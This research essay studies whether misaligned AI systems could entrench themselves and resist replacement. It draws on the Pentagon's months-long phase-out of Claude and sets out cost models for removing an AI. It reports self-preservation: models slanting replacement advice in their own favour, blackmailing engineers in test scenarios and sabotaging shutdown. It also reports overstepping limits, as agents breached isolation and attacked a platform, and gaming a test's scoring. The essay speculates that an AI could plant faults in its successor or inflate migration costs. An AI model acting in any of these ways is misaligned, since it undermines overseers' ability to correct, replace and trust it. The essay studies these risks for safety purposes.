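Changing models often means rewriting and testing software connections, which coding agents can do. The law firm in the previous section would have paid $300,000 for this work when it moved to a rival. If an agent saved 90% of that, the total cost of leaving would fall from $720,000 to $450,000. Most of the remainder is staff time and a month of poorer service while people get used to the new assistant, which faster coding would do little to reduce.

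*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also lowers switching costs. But each developer still has its own format for some of these connections, and stored memories are expensive to move, so switching can become harder even as the price of using a model falls.

If overseers suspect that an AI is misaligned, they also shouldn't let it manage its own replacement. It could leave faults in the new connections and then cite the resulting failures as a reason to keep it. Overseers would need another developer's coding agent to do the work, which is easy to find in a competitive market.

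### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly a developer can withdraw its best models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, according to All Things How. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had shut off both models for all customers by the next day. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

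Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. Anyone who had switched to Fable 5 could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before, and their old instructions and connections would probably still work. It is unclear how many did so and how many went to a rival.

For these customers T may have been only hours, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Going back would have been harder once they had rebuilt their systems around it and Anthropic had retired the older models.

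### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US military had used Claude for much longer. Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified networks, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. The two sides then fell out over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to stop using its products. The practical problem was similar to that of removing a misaligned model, though misalignment wasn't the reason for removing Claude.

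Defence leaders had already realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they risked losing access to it, according to Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief referred to in the title, later called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

Estimates of how long replacing Claude would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping one model for another was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The head of a government contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to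 18 months.

These people were partly describing different tasks. Installing a model is quick, but the military also has to reconnect it to other software, approve it for secret data and retrain the people who use it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military takes months to install even Microsoft Office. She also worried that staff who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would miss the different mistakes its successor made.

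The Reuters report, which Air Force Times (2026) carried that March, describes what the ban disrupted. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Parts of Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, needed rebuilding because they relied on workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The ban also took away Claude Code, which could have helped the military with the move.

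Some people delayed removing Claude. One technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Users' liking for Claude slowed its removal without Claude having to argue for itself.

In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September 10 about 90% of the work on those systems had moved off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters, and Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. On October 5 the BBC reported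 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

The process therefore took about seven months. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact. That is hard to reconcile with staff going back to Excel in March, though it may be true of Maven. Sankar and Michael also had reasons to say the replacement had gone well, since Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models and Michael had led the negotiations that broke down.

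Still, the Pentagon replaced a model its own leaders had considered indispensable, and did so faster than the 12 to 18 months one contractor had expected. This is the best real-world support for the view that models are too easy to replace to entrench themselves.

### A phase-out is not an off switch

The Pentagon limited the disruption by leaving Claude running while it prepared alternatives. The military continued to use Claude in operations in Iran after the ban. If the Pentagon had suspected Claude of serious misalignment, it would have had to choose between leaving a dangerous system in place for months and losing it before a substitute was ready.

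In the freight example, removing the entrenched AI at once would cost $20 billion, including $12 billion lost over 120 days without a substitute. If the ports kept it running until a substitute was ready, they would avoid that loss and perhaps all of the $5 billion in damage from an abrupt removal. They would still pay $3 billion for the migration and accept another 120 days of risk. If a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster is spread evenly over five years, the delay adds about $0.7 billion in expected harm. Gradual replacement would then cost about $3.7 billion, well below the $10 billion expected loss from leaving the AI on permanently. The ports should therefore replace it gradually, even though switching it off immediately would not be worth the cost.

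This works only if the AI doesn't react. A misaligned system that knew it had 120 days left might do all its damage before the handover, and the ports would pay for the migration and still suffer the disaster. Overseers could try to hide their plans, but that would be hard if the system read their email or scheduled their meetings.

### Replacing one AI with another

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia, but its dependence on AI in general may have grown. One official told Vincent they refused to look at any staff work that hadn't been through an AI at least once.

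Going back to human planners would be much harder than changing suppliers. Sankar says planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work has fallen from about 4,000 hours to four. Even if Palantir's figures overstate the gain, the military would need many more trained planners to match that pace, and finding them would take years.

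So T can be short for every individual model and very long for AI as a whole. A short T for each model is enough to remove one bad model while the others are sound. It doesn't help with the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen even if every model did what its users asked.

### When the substitute is misaligned too

Companies train their models in similar ways, often on similar data, and reward them for similar things. Demirer and colleagues note that some models on the market learned by imitating the outputs of others. If one model has developed hidden goals, its closest substitutes may have developed them for the same reasons.

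The shutdown condition can take this into account. Let s be the probability that the substitute is misaligned, and suppose it would then do as much harm as the original. Replacing the original lowers the expected harm only by the difference between the two risks, so overseers should replace it if

(p − s) × H > C.

Suppose the ports have a substitute ready, so C is only $1 billion. They think there is a 10% chance that their current AI is misaligned and would do $100 billion of harm. If the substitute has a 2% chance of doing the same harm, switching prevents $8 billion of expected harm and is worthwhile. If the substitute's chance is 9.5%, switching prevents only $0.5 billion of expected harm, which is less than C, so they should keep their current AI.

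The two probabilities are also connected. If the ports found proof that their AI was misaligned, p would rise to 100%, and they should become more suspicious of the substitute too. Even if s then rose to 50%, they should still switch, because that would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. But the other $50 billion would remain, and the only way to avoid it might be to stop using AI for the job. The removal cost would then include everything the ports had lost by giving up their planners and old software.

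No one knows how closely misalignment in one company's models would predict misalignment in another's. Different developers make different mistakes, and two misaligned systems might have incompatible goals. An AI would gain nothing from being replaced by one with different goals, so it would still have a reason to resist. But the new system could be just as dangerous for the overseers as the old one.

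In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has strong competitors. The US government orders OpenBrain to shut down its misaligned model, Agent-4, which is easier to accept because another company's model is available. China's leading model is also misaligned and has secretly allied itself with Agent-4. Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of other governments, which have more to lose by refusing because they have no comparable model of their own. The scenario is fiction, but its reasoning about the governments is sound, because competition between developers makes a model easier to remove only for those who can get access to a rival model.

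### Agents with a history

Claude may also have been easier to replace at the Pentagon than an AI agent would be. According to Lauren Kahn, the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent that acts by itself. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information and had no direct connection to weapons.

Suppose a company lets its AI agent approve payments of up to $500 in its first month. The agent makes few mistakes, and after two years the limit is $50,000. By then the agent has also learned which suppliers always invoice late and which discounts the company has agreed to informally. If the company replaces the agent, it has to either trust an untested one with $50,000 payments or go back to having people approve them until the new agent has proved itself. Choosing a more capable model won't shorten this period much, because the company still needs time to see how it behaves.

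The same applies to every permission the agent has gathered, such as permission to change passwords, order parts or sign off on deliveries. None of this requires deception. A company could avoid much of it by writing down what the agent has learned and regularly giving some of the work to a second agent. A misaligned agent would have a reason to make itself the only one with that experience.

### The easiest replacement

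The company could avoid the delay by giving the same permissions to the same developer's next model. Managers might feel safer doing this than trusting a model from another developer. OpenRouter customers also seem to prefer staying with the same developer when they switch models. Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly declined, while use of competing models showed no obvious change. Demirer and colleagues describe the same pattern across the Sonnet family. The model that Anthropic's customers could fall back on in June 2026 also came from the same lineage.

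A successor from the same lineage might inherit whatever was wrong with the original. Its developer may reuse the data and reward signals that caused the problem, or let the old model help train the new one, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario. A misaligned model might even recommend its successor if it expected the successor to share its goals.

Developers do fix faults between models. For example, OpenAI changed its training after GPT-4o became sycophantic, but only after users complained. If a model hid its goals well, its developer would get no such warning, and customers could replace the model every year without removing the problem.

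## What abilities and dispositions lasting entrenchment would take

To entrench itself deliberately, a misaligned system would have to make its removal more disruptive over months or years without making its overseers suspicious. Hidden goals that pass from one model to the next don't by themselves make any model disruptive to remove. Deliberate entrenchment takes certain abilities and dispositions (lasting tendencies to act in one way rather than another). The hospital's scheduler would need all of these to carry out the whole strategy.

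| Requirement | What the scheduler would need it for |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of its situation | Finding out that the managers review its contract every spring |
| Long-term planning | Choosing rules today that will make it hard to replace in two years |
| Memory | Continuing in March what it began in October |
| Influence over decisions | Persuading the managers not to buy a backup or train a new planner |
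| Coordination among copies | Giving every manager the same inflated estimate of the migration cost |
| Persistent goals | Aiming at the same thing when it draws up rotas and when it writes code |
| A stake in the future | Minding whether it, or a successor, is still running next year |
| Patience | Taking trouble now for a benefit that comes much later |
| Consistency | Acting on its preferences as well as expressing them |

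The models of late 2026 come closer to having the abilities than the dispositions, though the evidence on both is patchy.

### Knowing who can remove it

Language models learn from their training data that companies retire old models. An agent with access to a hospital's email can also find out who approves the scheduling contract and when it expires. MuZero, a game-playing AI, has less information than this about how it could be switched off.

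*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fitted AI assistants in general, even though models differed in their behaviour. It compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did, using other models' behaviour as a baseline. In tests of how models act as agents, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models. Frontier models from three laboratories were better than smaller ones at predicting how an AI assistant would behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

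The scheduler would need an accurate picture of its own habits to judge whether its successor was likely to share its goals, but not to look up a contract date.

### Planning two years ahead

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore finish an eight-hour task much faster, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work unsupervised for eight hours.

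*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The freight AI took two years, or about 4,000 working hours, to entrench itself. If the trend continued, the length of tasks models can finish would grow from 40 hours to 4,000 in about two years.

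That projection depends more on the trend than on the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that large in today's horizon would shift the projected date by about four months.

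Cheating makes individual scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The higher figure was far outside the range that METR's tasks could then measure reliably.

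A bigger difficulty is that these tasks mostly have a clear goal and an automatic check, and entrenchment has neither. The scheduler would have to judge which manager was open to persuasion, or whether a rival's sales pitch was going well, and it might not learn for a year whether it was right. Models are weaker at this kind of work. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

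But entrenchment may not need a long plan. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Much of what the freight AI did could be split up in the same way. If a system chose between otherwise equally good solutions by picking the one only it could maintain, each choice would raise T a little and take no more than a few minutes. This habit needs no foresight, but a system with only this habit couldn't respond when the port authority hires a second supplier.

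Many small steps also create many chances of discovery. If each has a 2% chance of making someone suspicious, the chance that at least one of 100 steps does so is 87%. Lowering that to about 10% would require a risk of 0.1% per step. A model that succeeds at half its week-long tasks is far from that reliable, unless the steps are so ordinary that nobody would question them.

### Picking up where it left off

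Each session with a language model normally starts from the same weights. The model therefore loses what it worked out in earlier sessions unless it was recorded somewhere, such as in the model's stored memories, a project file or code comments.

A written plan would be risky, because overseers could read it, or wipe it without knowing what it was. But the scheduler could do without one in two ways. First, if it writes a scheduling rule that nobody else understands, the rule stays in the system whether or not any later session remembers why. Second, a later session with the same weights, facing the same contract review, might reach the same conclusions again. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the railway station without having agreed on it, and copies of one model think far more alike than friends do. Reaching the same conclusions independently works for obvious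 moves, but not for an elaborate plan whose next step depends on what happened in earlier sessions.

### Influence over decisions

AI laboratories give models their best chance to shape what replaces them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusions about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check these conclusions closely. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a smaller role for AI. It finds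 no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Doing much of the work is different from choosing its direction, and METR's failed test designs suggest that models are still poor at choosing direction. But a coding agent makes many small decisions about how software fits together. Some of them turn out to matter, as with the Claude Code workflows behind parts of Maven, though nobody has suggested that Claude intended this.

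The measured effects on purchasing are small, as Dubash and Friedler found when models ranked their own makers' products. An AI may not need to persuade anyone about staffing, since the hospital left its two rota planners' posts unfilled without any prompting from the scheduler.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

The largest known case of coordination among AI agents took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity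 came from copies of one internal OpenAI model.

The agents divided up the work and passed on results. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, which others broke into smaller jobs and handed on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that one agent. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for what they called the "collective".

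OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, and they were not trying to stay switched on. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

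The incident shows that current models can organise themselves on a scale that entrenchment would rarely require. It also shows that they can badly misjudge their situation. They spent days worrying about a check on their answers that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never applied. The evidence is limited because OpenAI set the period and questions the investigators could cover, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material.

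A scheduler that wanted to mislead its managers would also need its copies to give the same answers. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of repeating an inflated estimate of the migration cost. If the managers ask five copies separately, there is a 41% chance that at least one gives a different figure. Agents that can't exchange messages would have to reason alike every time to keep their answers consistent.

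### Preferences and what models do about them

The agents in July were all trying to pass the same test because OpenAI had set it for them. Lasting entrenchment would require a model to pursue the same goal in every task, whatever its instructions.

Models have some stable preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which had no obvious source in what the developers had trained for. This gives some support to the worry that training produces goals nobody chose. But a preference for less tedious work is very different from a goal that spans years. It might even give a model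 a reason not to entrench itself, because an indispensable system gets more work, much of it dull.

A preference also has to affect what the model does. In February 2026, Slama and colleagues tested when models' preferences predict their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. That paper's own experiment kept the task the same and changed only what would happen if the model succeeded. The model did not produce better work for outcomes it preferred.

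*Value Leakage* (2026) provides contrary evidence. How long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. The researchers stopped each attempt after 300 turns to limit the expense. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that limit in 106 of 850 attempts, mostly in the conditions where models were most persistent.

These results may be compatible. A model that already writes as well as it can can't write better for a cause it likes, but it can always try again or advise someone differently. If so, the gap between preferences and performance is less reassuring than it seems, because deliberate entrenchment mostly requires slanted advice rather than better work. Slama and colleagues found that preferences did show up in advice.

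### Patience and wanting to continue

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh, which found that language models were less patient than people when choosing between sooner and later rewards. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a choice on a questionnaire may not predict how an agent behaves over months.

Small differences in patience matter a lot over two years. If a system values each day 1% less than the day before, a benefit two years away is worth less than a thousandth of the same benefit today. At 0.1% a day, it keeps nearly half its value. The more patient system might therefore entrench itself to get that benefit, while the other would have little reason to.

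Lasting entrenchment also requires a system to care whether it, or a successor, keeps running. Checking that a model leaves safety monitoring alone would not show whether it has this disposition, because a system can make itself hard to replace without touching the monitoring. It could do so through good service and a little self-serving advice, which would not set off an alarm.

The agents in the July incident were trying to get a passing score on their current task, a goal that ends with the task. The argument for deliberate entrenchment starts from the premise that an AI has a goal that continues after the task is done. Experiments in which models face being replaced test for such a goal more directly.

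### What "itself" refers to

Whether entrenchment makes sense for a language model depends on what it would be protecting. This is less clear than when a person tries to become indispensable, because a model may run as thousands of copies at once, most of which finish within hours, and its developer retires it within a few years.

| What the AI tries to preserve | When that ends | Would entrenchment help? |
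|---|---|---|
| The current run | Within hours or days | Hardly, because the run ends before the removal cost has risen |
| The model in service | When the developer retires it | Yes, if the model can do it quickly |
| The stored weights | When the developer deletes them | Very little, because weights can survive without running |
| The model lineage | When the developer stops building on earlier models | Yes, by keeping customers with the developer |
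| A goal in the world | When no system pursues it any longer | Only if the replacement would have a different goal |

A single run would gain almost nothing from a plan that takes two years. The model itself might not last long enough either. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, apart from a few days in August 2025, so a two-year plan started on its release day would still have had three months left when it was removed.

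The effects of entrenchment could still last after the model that planned it is replaced. The port authority, for example, would be without the old software it had thrown away. But the benefit would go to whichever AI took over the job, which might come from a rival company. A model that cared only about its own survival would have spent years on work that benefited a different model. If it cared about later models from the same company, it would have a reason to favour that company over others, and its advice would then look the same as advice that served the company's commercial interests.

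In the July incident, at least, agents did work to help others. One agent passed everything it had learned to another with the same task and a larger budget. Agents also risked their own runs to help the group. This would fit with their caring more about cracking the test than about which of them cracked it, though some also had little left to lose because they thought they would fail the test anyway.

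Whether copies of an AI share a goal matters more for entrenchment than how many copies there are. If each copy of the freight AI aims to be the one that keeps running, the copies have the same kind of goal but their goals conflict, as when two people both want the last seat on a bus. They then have no reason to make sacrifices for each other. If they all aim to have the ports run in a particular way that the overseers would reject, any copy can carry on the work of any other, and so can the next model if it has the same goal. These copies would cooperate well, but they would have little reason to resist being replaced by one another.

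An AI of the second kind would object to being replaced only if the new system had different goals. It could accept routine upgrades and resist only when its overseers had noticed a fault and wanted a model without it. To tell these cases apart, it would have to know its own goals and whether the new model shared them. Current models are bad at recognising even their own habits.

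## Whether language models argue for their own retention and foster reliance

A language model could try to stay in service by exaggerating the drawbacks of replacing it when a company asks for its advice. This requires no memory or long-term plan. Researchers have tested whether models do this, and whether they resort to cruder methods such as blackmail and sabotage. Many models favour themselves when asked whether they should be replaced, but it is much harder to establish why.

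### One decision, two roles

Replacing software costs money, so an AI that warns its owner about migration costs may be right. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* with a role-swap test, which gives a model the same replacement decision as the incumbent and as the challenger to see whether its answer changes. Its answer should stay the same, because the costs and benefits of switching don't depend on which system is giving the advice.

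The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scores higher on average across three to five standard tests. The gap between the two averages was never more than 5 percentage points, and in about half of the scenarios it was below 2. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. The four possible pairs of answers are shown here for three of the models.

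| Advice as incumbent | Advice as challenger | Grok 4 Fast | gpt-oss-20b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Replace | 22.8% | 41.4% | 66.3% |
| Keep | Keep | 0.2% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Keep | Replace | 77.0% | 54.8% | 3.7% |
| Replace | Keep | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.7% |

A model that gives the same advice in both roles is consistent, even if it is too cautious or too keen on upgrades. The self-preservation rate counts the cases in which the model favours itself both times:

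self-preservation rate = scenarios with "keep" as incumbent and "replace" as challenger / all scenarios.

Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. (The headline rates below differ slightly from the breakdown above.)

| Self-preservation rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.5%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.8%), GPT-5.1 (20.3%) |
| 25% to 40% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.7%), Phi-4 (27.5%), Llama 3.3 70B (28.5%), GPT-5 Nano (28.5%), GPT-5 (31.8%), Qwen3-30B-Thinking (33.2%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (39.9%) |
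| 40% to 60% | Qwen3-8B (41.6%), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (42.1%), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (44.2%), GPT-5 Mini (46.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (49.4%), gpt-oss-120b (51.5%), gpt-oss-20b (54.8%), Olmo 3.1 32B (56.6%) |
| Above 60% | GPT-5.2 (61.3%), Llama 3.1 8B (66.2%), Qwen3-30B-Instruct (76.6%), Mistral Nemo (76.9%), Grok 4 Fast (77.7%) |

General ability doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 had the best score of the group on a hard science exam and Mistral Nemo had one of the worst, yet both showed the bias at high rates. The rate also tripled between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which are consecutive versions. Since the bias can change this much from one release to the next, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, the results may not hold for newer models.

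A model that answered at random would score 25%, so a low rate such as GPT-5.1's 20.3% does not by itself show that the model was consistent. Comparing how often a model recommends keeping the incumbent in each role helps to interpret the rate. Grok 4 Fast did so in about 77% of scenarios when it was the incumbent and almost never when it was the challenger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% when it was the incumbent and 30% when it was the challenger, and its advice changed with its role in more than a quarter of scenarios, usually to its own disadvantage.

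### Costs that only the incumbent mentions

In one scenario, the current system scored lower than the new one on all four tests, by an average of 1.7 points. The model wrote in its reasoning that the new system looked better in every respect. It then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." None of these concerns appeared in the prompt. In its final answer, the model described the improvements as modest and recommended keeping the current system.

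Migliarini and colleagues often found this pattern. Models cited switching costs, operational risks and proven reliability when they were the incumbents, but as challengers they dismissed such costs and called the same small gap a critical competitive advantage. The bias was strongest when the gap was small, because a reasonable person could then argue either way.

The researchers also had models compare the two systems as an outsider with no stake in the decision, to see which role was distorting the advice. Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its own outsider verdict in about 87% of scenarios when it was the challenger but in only 32% when it was the incumbent, so most of this model's distortion came from resisting replacement. But gpt-oss-20b, as an outsider, mostly agreed with the incumbent when the gap between the systems was small, presumably because a tiny improvement isn't worth the trouble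 of switching.

A further version of the test made the incumbent a known security risk, more likely than its rival to produce malicious or vulnerable code. The bias persisted in all six models tested, at rates between 31% and 78%. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the bias does not depend on what is at stake, although compared with the ordinary test it rose in three models and fell by 11 to 18 percentage points in the other three. All six models had downloadable weights, and most were small.

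Advice like this could have protected the freight AI even before it made itself harder to replace. At that point, removing it would have cost $1 billion, half of it for migration. If the AI had persuaded the ports that migration would cost $3 billion, they would have estimated C, the cost of removal, at $3.5 billion. They would then have needed a 3.5% probability of misalignment before acting, rather than 1%.

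The ports could run their own role-swap test by telling the AI that it is the challenger and asking again what migration would cost. If its answer fell to $0.5 billion, they would know not to rely on its figures, but they would still need someone else to tell them which figure was right.

### What makes a model give way

Giving a model more time to reason reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 70% at its lowest reasoning setting, 55% at the middle one and 38% at the highest. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 86% without reasoning to 42% with it. Reasoning may help a model separate the comparison of scores from the question of which system it is, and may also help the model detect that it is being tested.

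Some models showed signs of recognizing the test. One wrote that it might be a trick and that the safe answer was to recommend further evaluation. To check whether such suspicions were hiding a larger bias, the researchers suppressed, in two models, the internal signal associated with being tested. The self-preservation rate did not rise in either, which is some evidence that the models weren't behaving well only because they suspected a test. The researchers could not run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed signs of noticing its own conflict of interest in 43% of its outputs.

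Short additions to the prompt also made a difference. These are the rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B.

| Added to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The company will also ask a competitor and compare answers | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
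| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate varied by around 15 points between runs, so the smaller differences in its column may be due to chance. Describing the successor as a continuation of the incumbent lowered the rate in both versions. The model may have counted a close relative as itself, or it may have learned that people usually accept updates to software they already own.

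The researchers then replaced the invented scores with published results for real models and told each model its real identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had stronger results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 similarly favoured GPT-5.2 over models from other companies, citing, for example, compatibility with OpenAI's other products.

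This pattern fits the companies' commercial interests better than it fits self-preservation, unless the models' self-preservation extends to their whole lineage. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether companies trained the models to have this preference or the models learned it from text about product families.

### Advocates and pushovers

Role-play could explain much of the bias. The prompt casts the model as one of two parties to a dispute and often asks whether management should keep "you". A model may take this as a cue to argue for its side. The reasoning quoted above seems to fit this explanation, since the model decided what to argue before weighing anything. Models also changed sides when the prompt put them on the other side, much as GPT-4o favoured whichever company it was told had made it.

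Qwen3-30B-Instruct still had a rate of 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement, and Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign of an objective that competes with explicit instructions. But the reasoning version of the same model fell to 3%, so the 32% looks more like a weaker model following an instruction badly than a wish to survive. The researchers also acknowledge that their test measures what models choose and not why.

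Even if a model argues for its own retention only because it is playing a role, this would still be a problem for overseers. An AI that a company has used for three years is already the incumbent, so no prompt has to give it that role. If it argues one-sidedly for staying whenever the company considers replacing it, its advice will make removal look more expensive than it is, whether or not the AI has any lasting goal.

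A model can also give way too easily. With the published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, with rates from 51% to 100% of trials. It even accepted GPT-5, which had scored 69% on the science exam compared with Claude's 83%. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect deference more than good judgment. An AI that never defends itself can't raise C by arguing, but it also can't warn overseers that a substitute is worse. That would matter if they were replacing a sound system with one more likely to be misaligned.

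### Pleas and blackmail

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it for more drastic resistance. The company's report on the model, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, describes a fictional office where Claude read emails implying that a new AI would soon replace it, and others revealing that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. When the scenario gave it more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

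Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies, and Salib (2025) summarises the results in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. In one comparison of five leading models from five companies, every model chose blackmail in at least 79% of runs, and the highest rate was 96%. None chose blackmail in control runs without a threat of replacement.

In some runs, the model was told that its successor would have exactly the same goals, so an AI that cared only about its goals would have had little reason to object to being replaced. Many models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that nobody could verify the claim about the successor, while others stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic said it was unclear how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

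The scenarios were designed to leave the models few alternatives to blackmail. Salib notes that in some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Without those emails, many models would probably have tried persuasion first. Models also blackmailed less often when they said they suspected a test, so they might behave worse in a situation they believed was real than in an obvious test.

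Blackmail is very different from entrenchment. Most of the damage would fall on one executive, so the company would lose little more by switching the AI off. Blackmail also exposes the AI as soon as anyone reports it. The results show that models would act against their overseers to avoid replacement when a scenario pushed them towards it, but not what the same models would do if they ran a hospital for two years.

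### Finishing the job

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, offered conflicting instructions as a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The model had been told to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which took priority. They ran a similar test at Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When instructed in advance to allow the shutdown, the model complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. It did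 so even when told that the company would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

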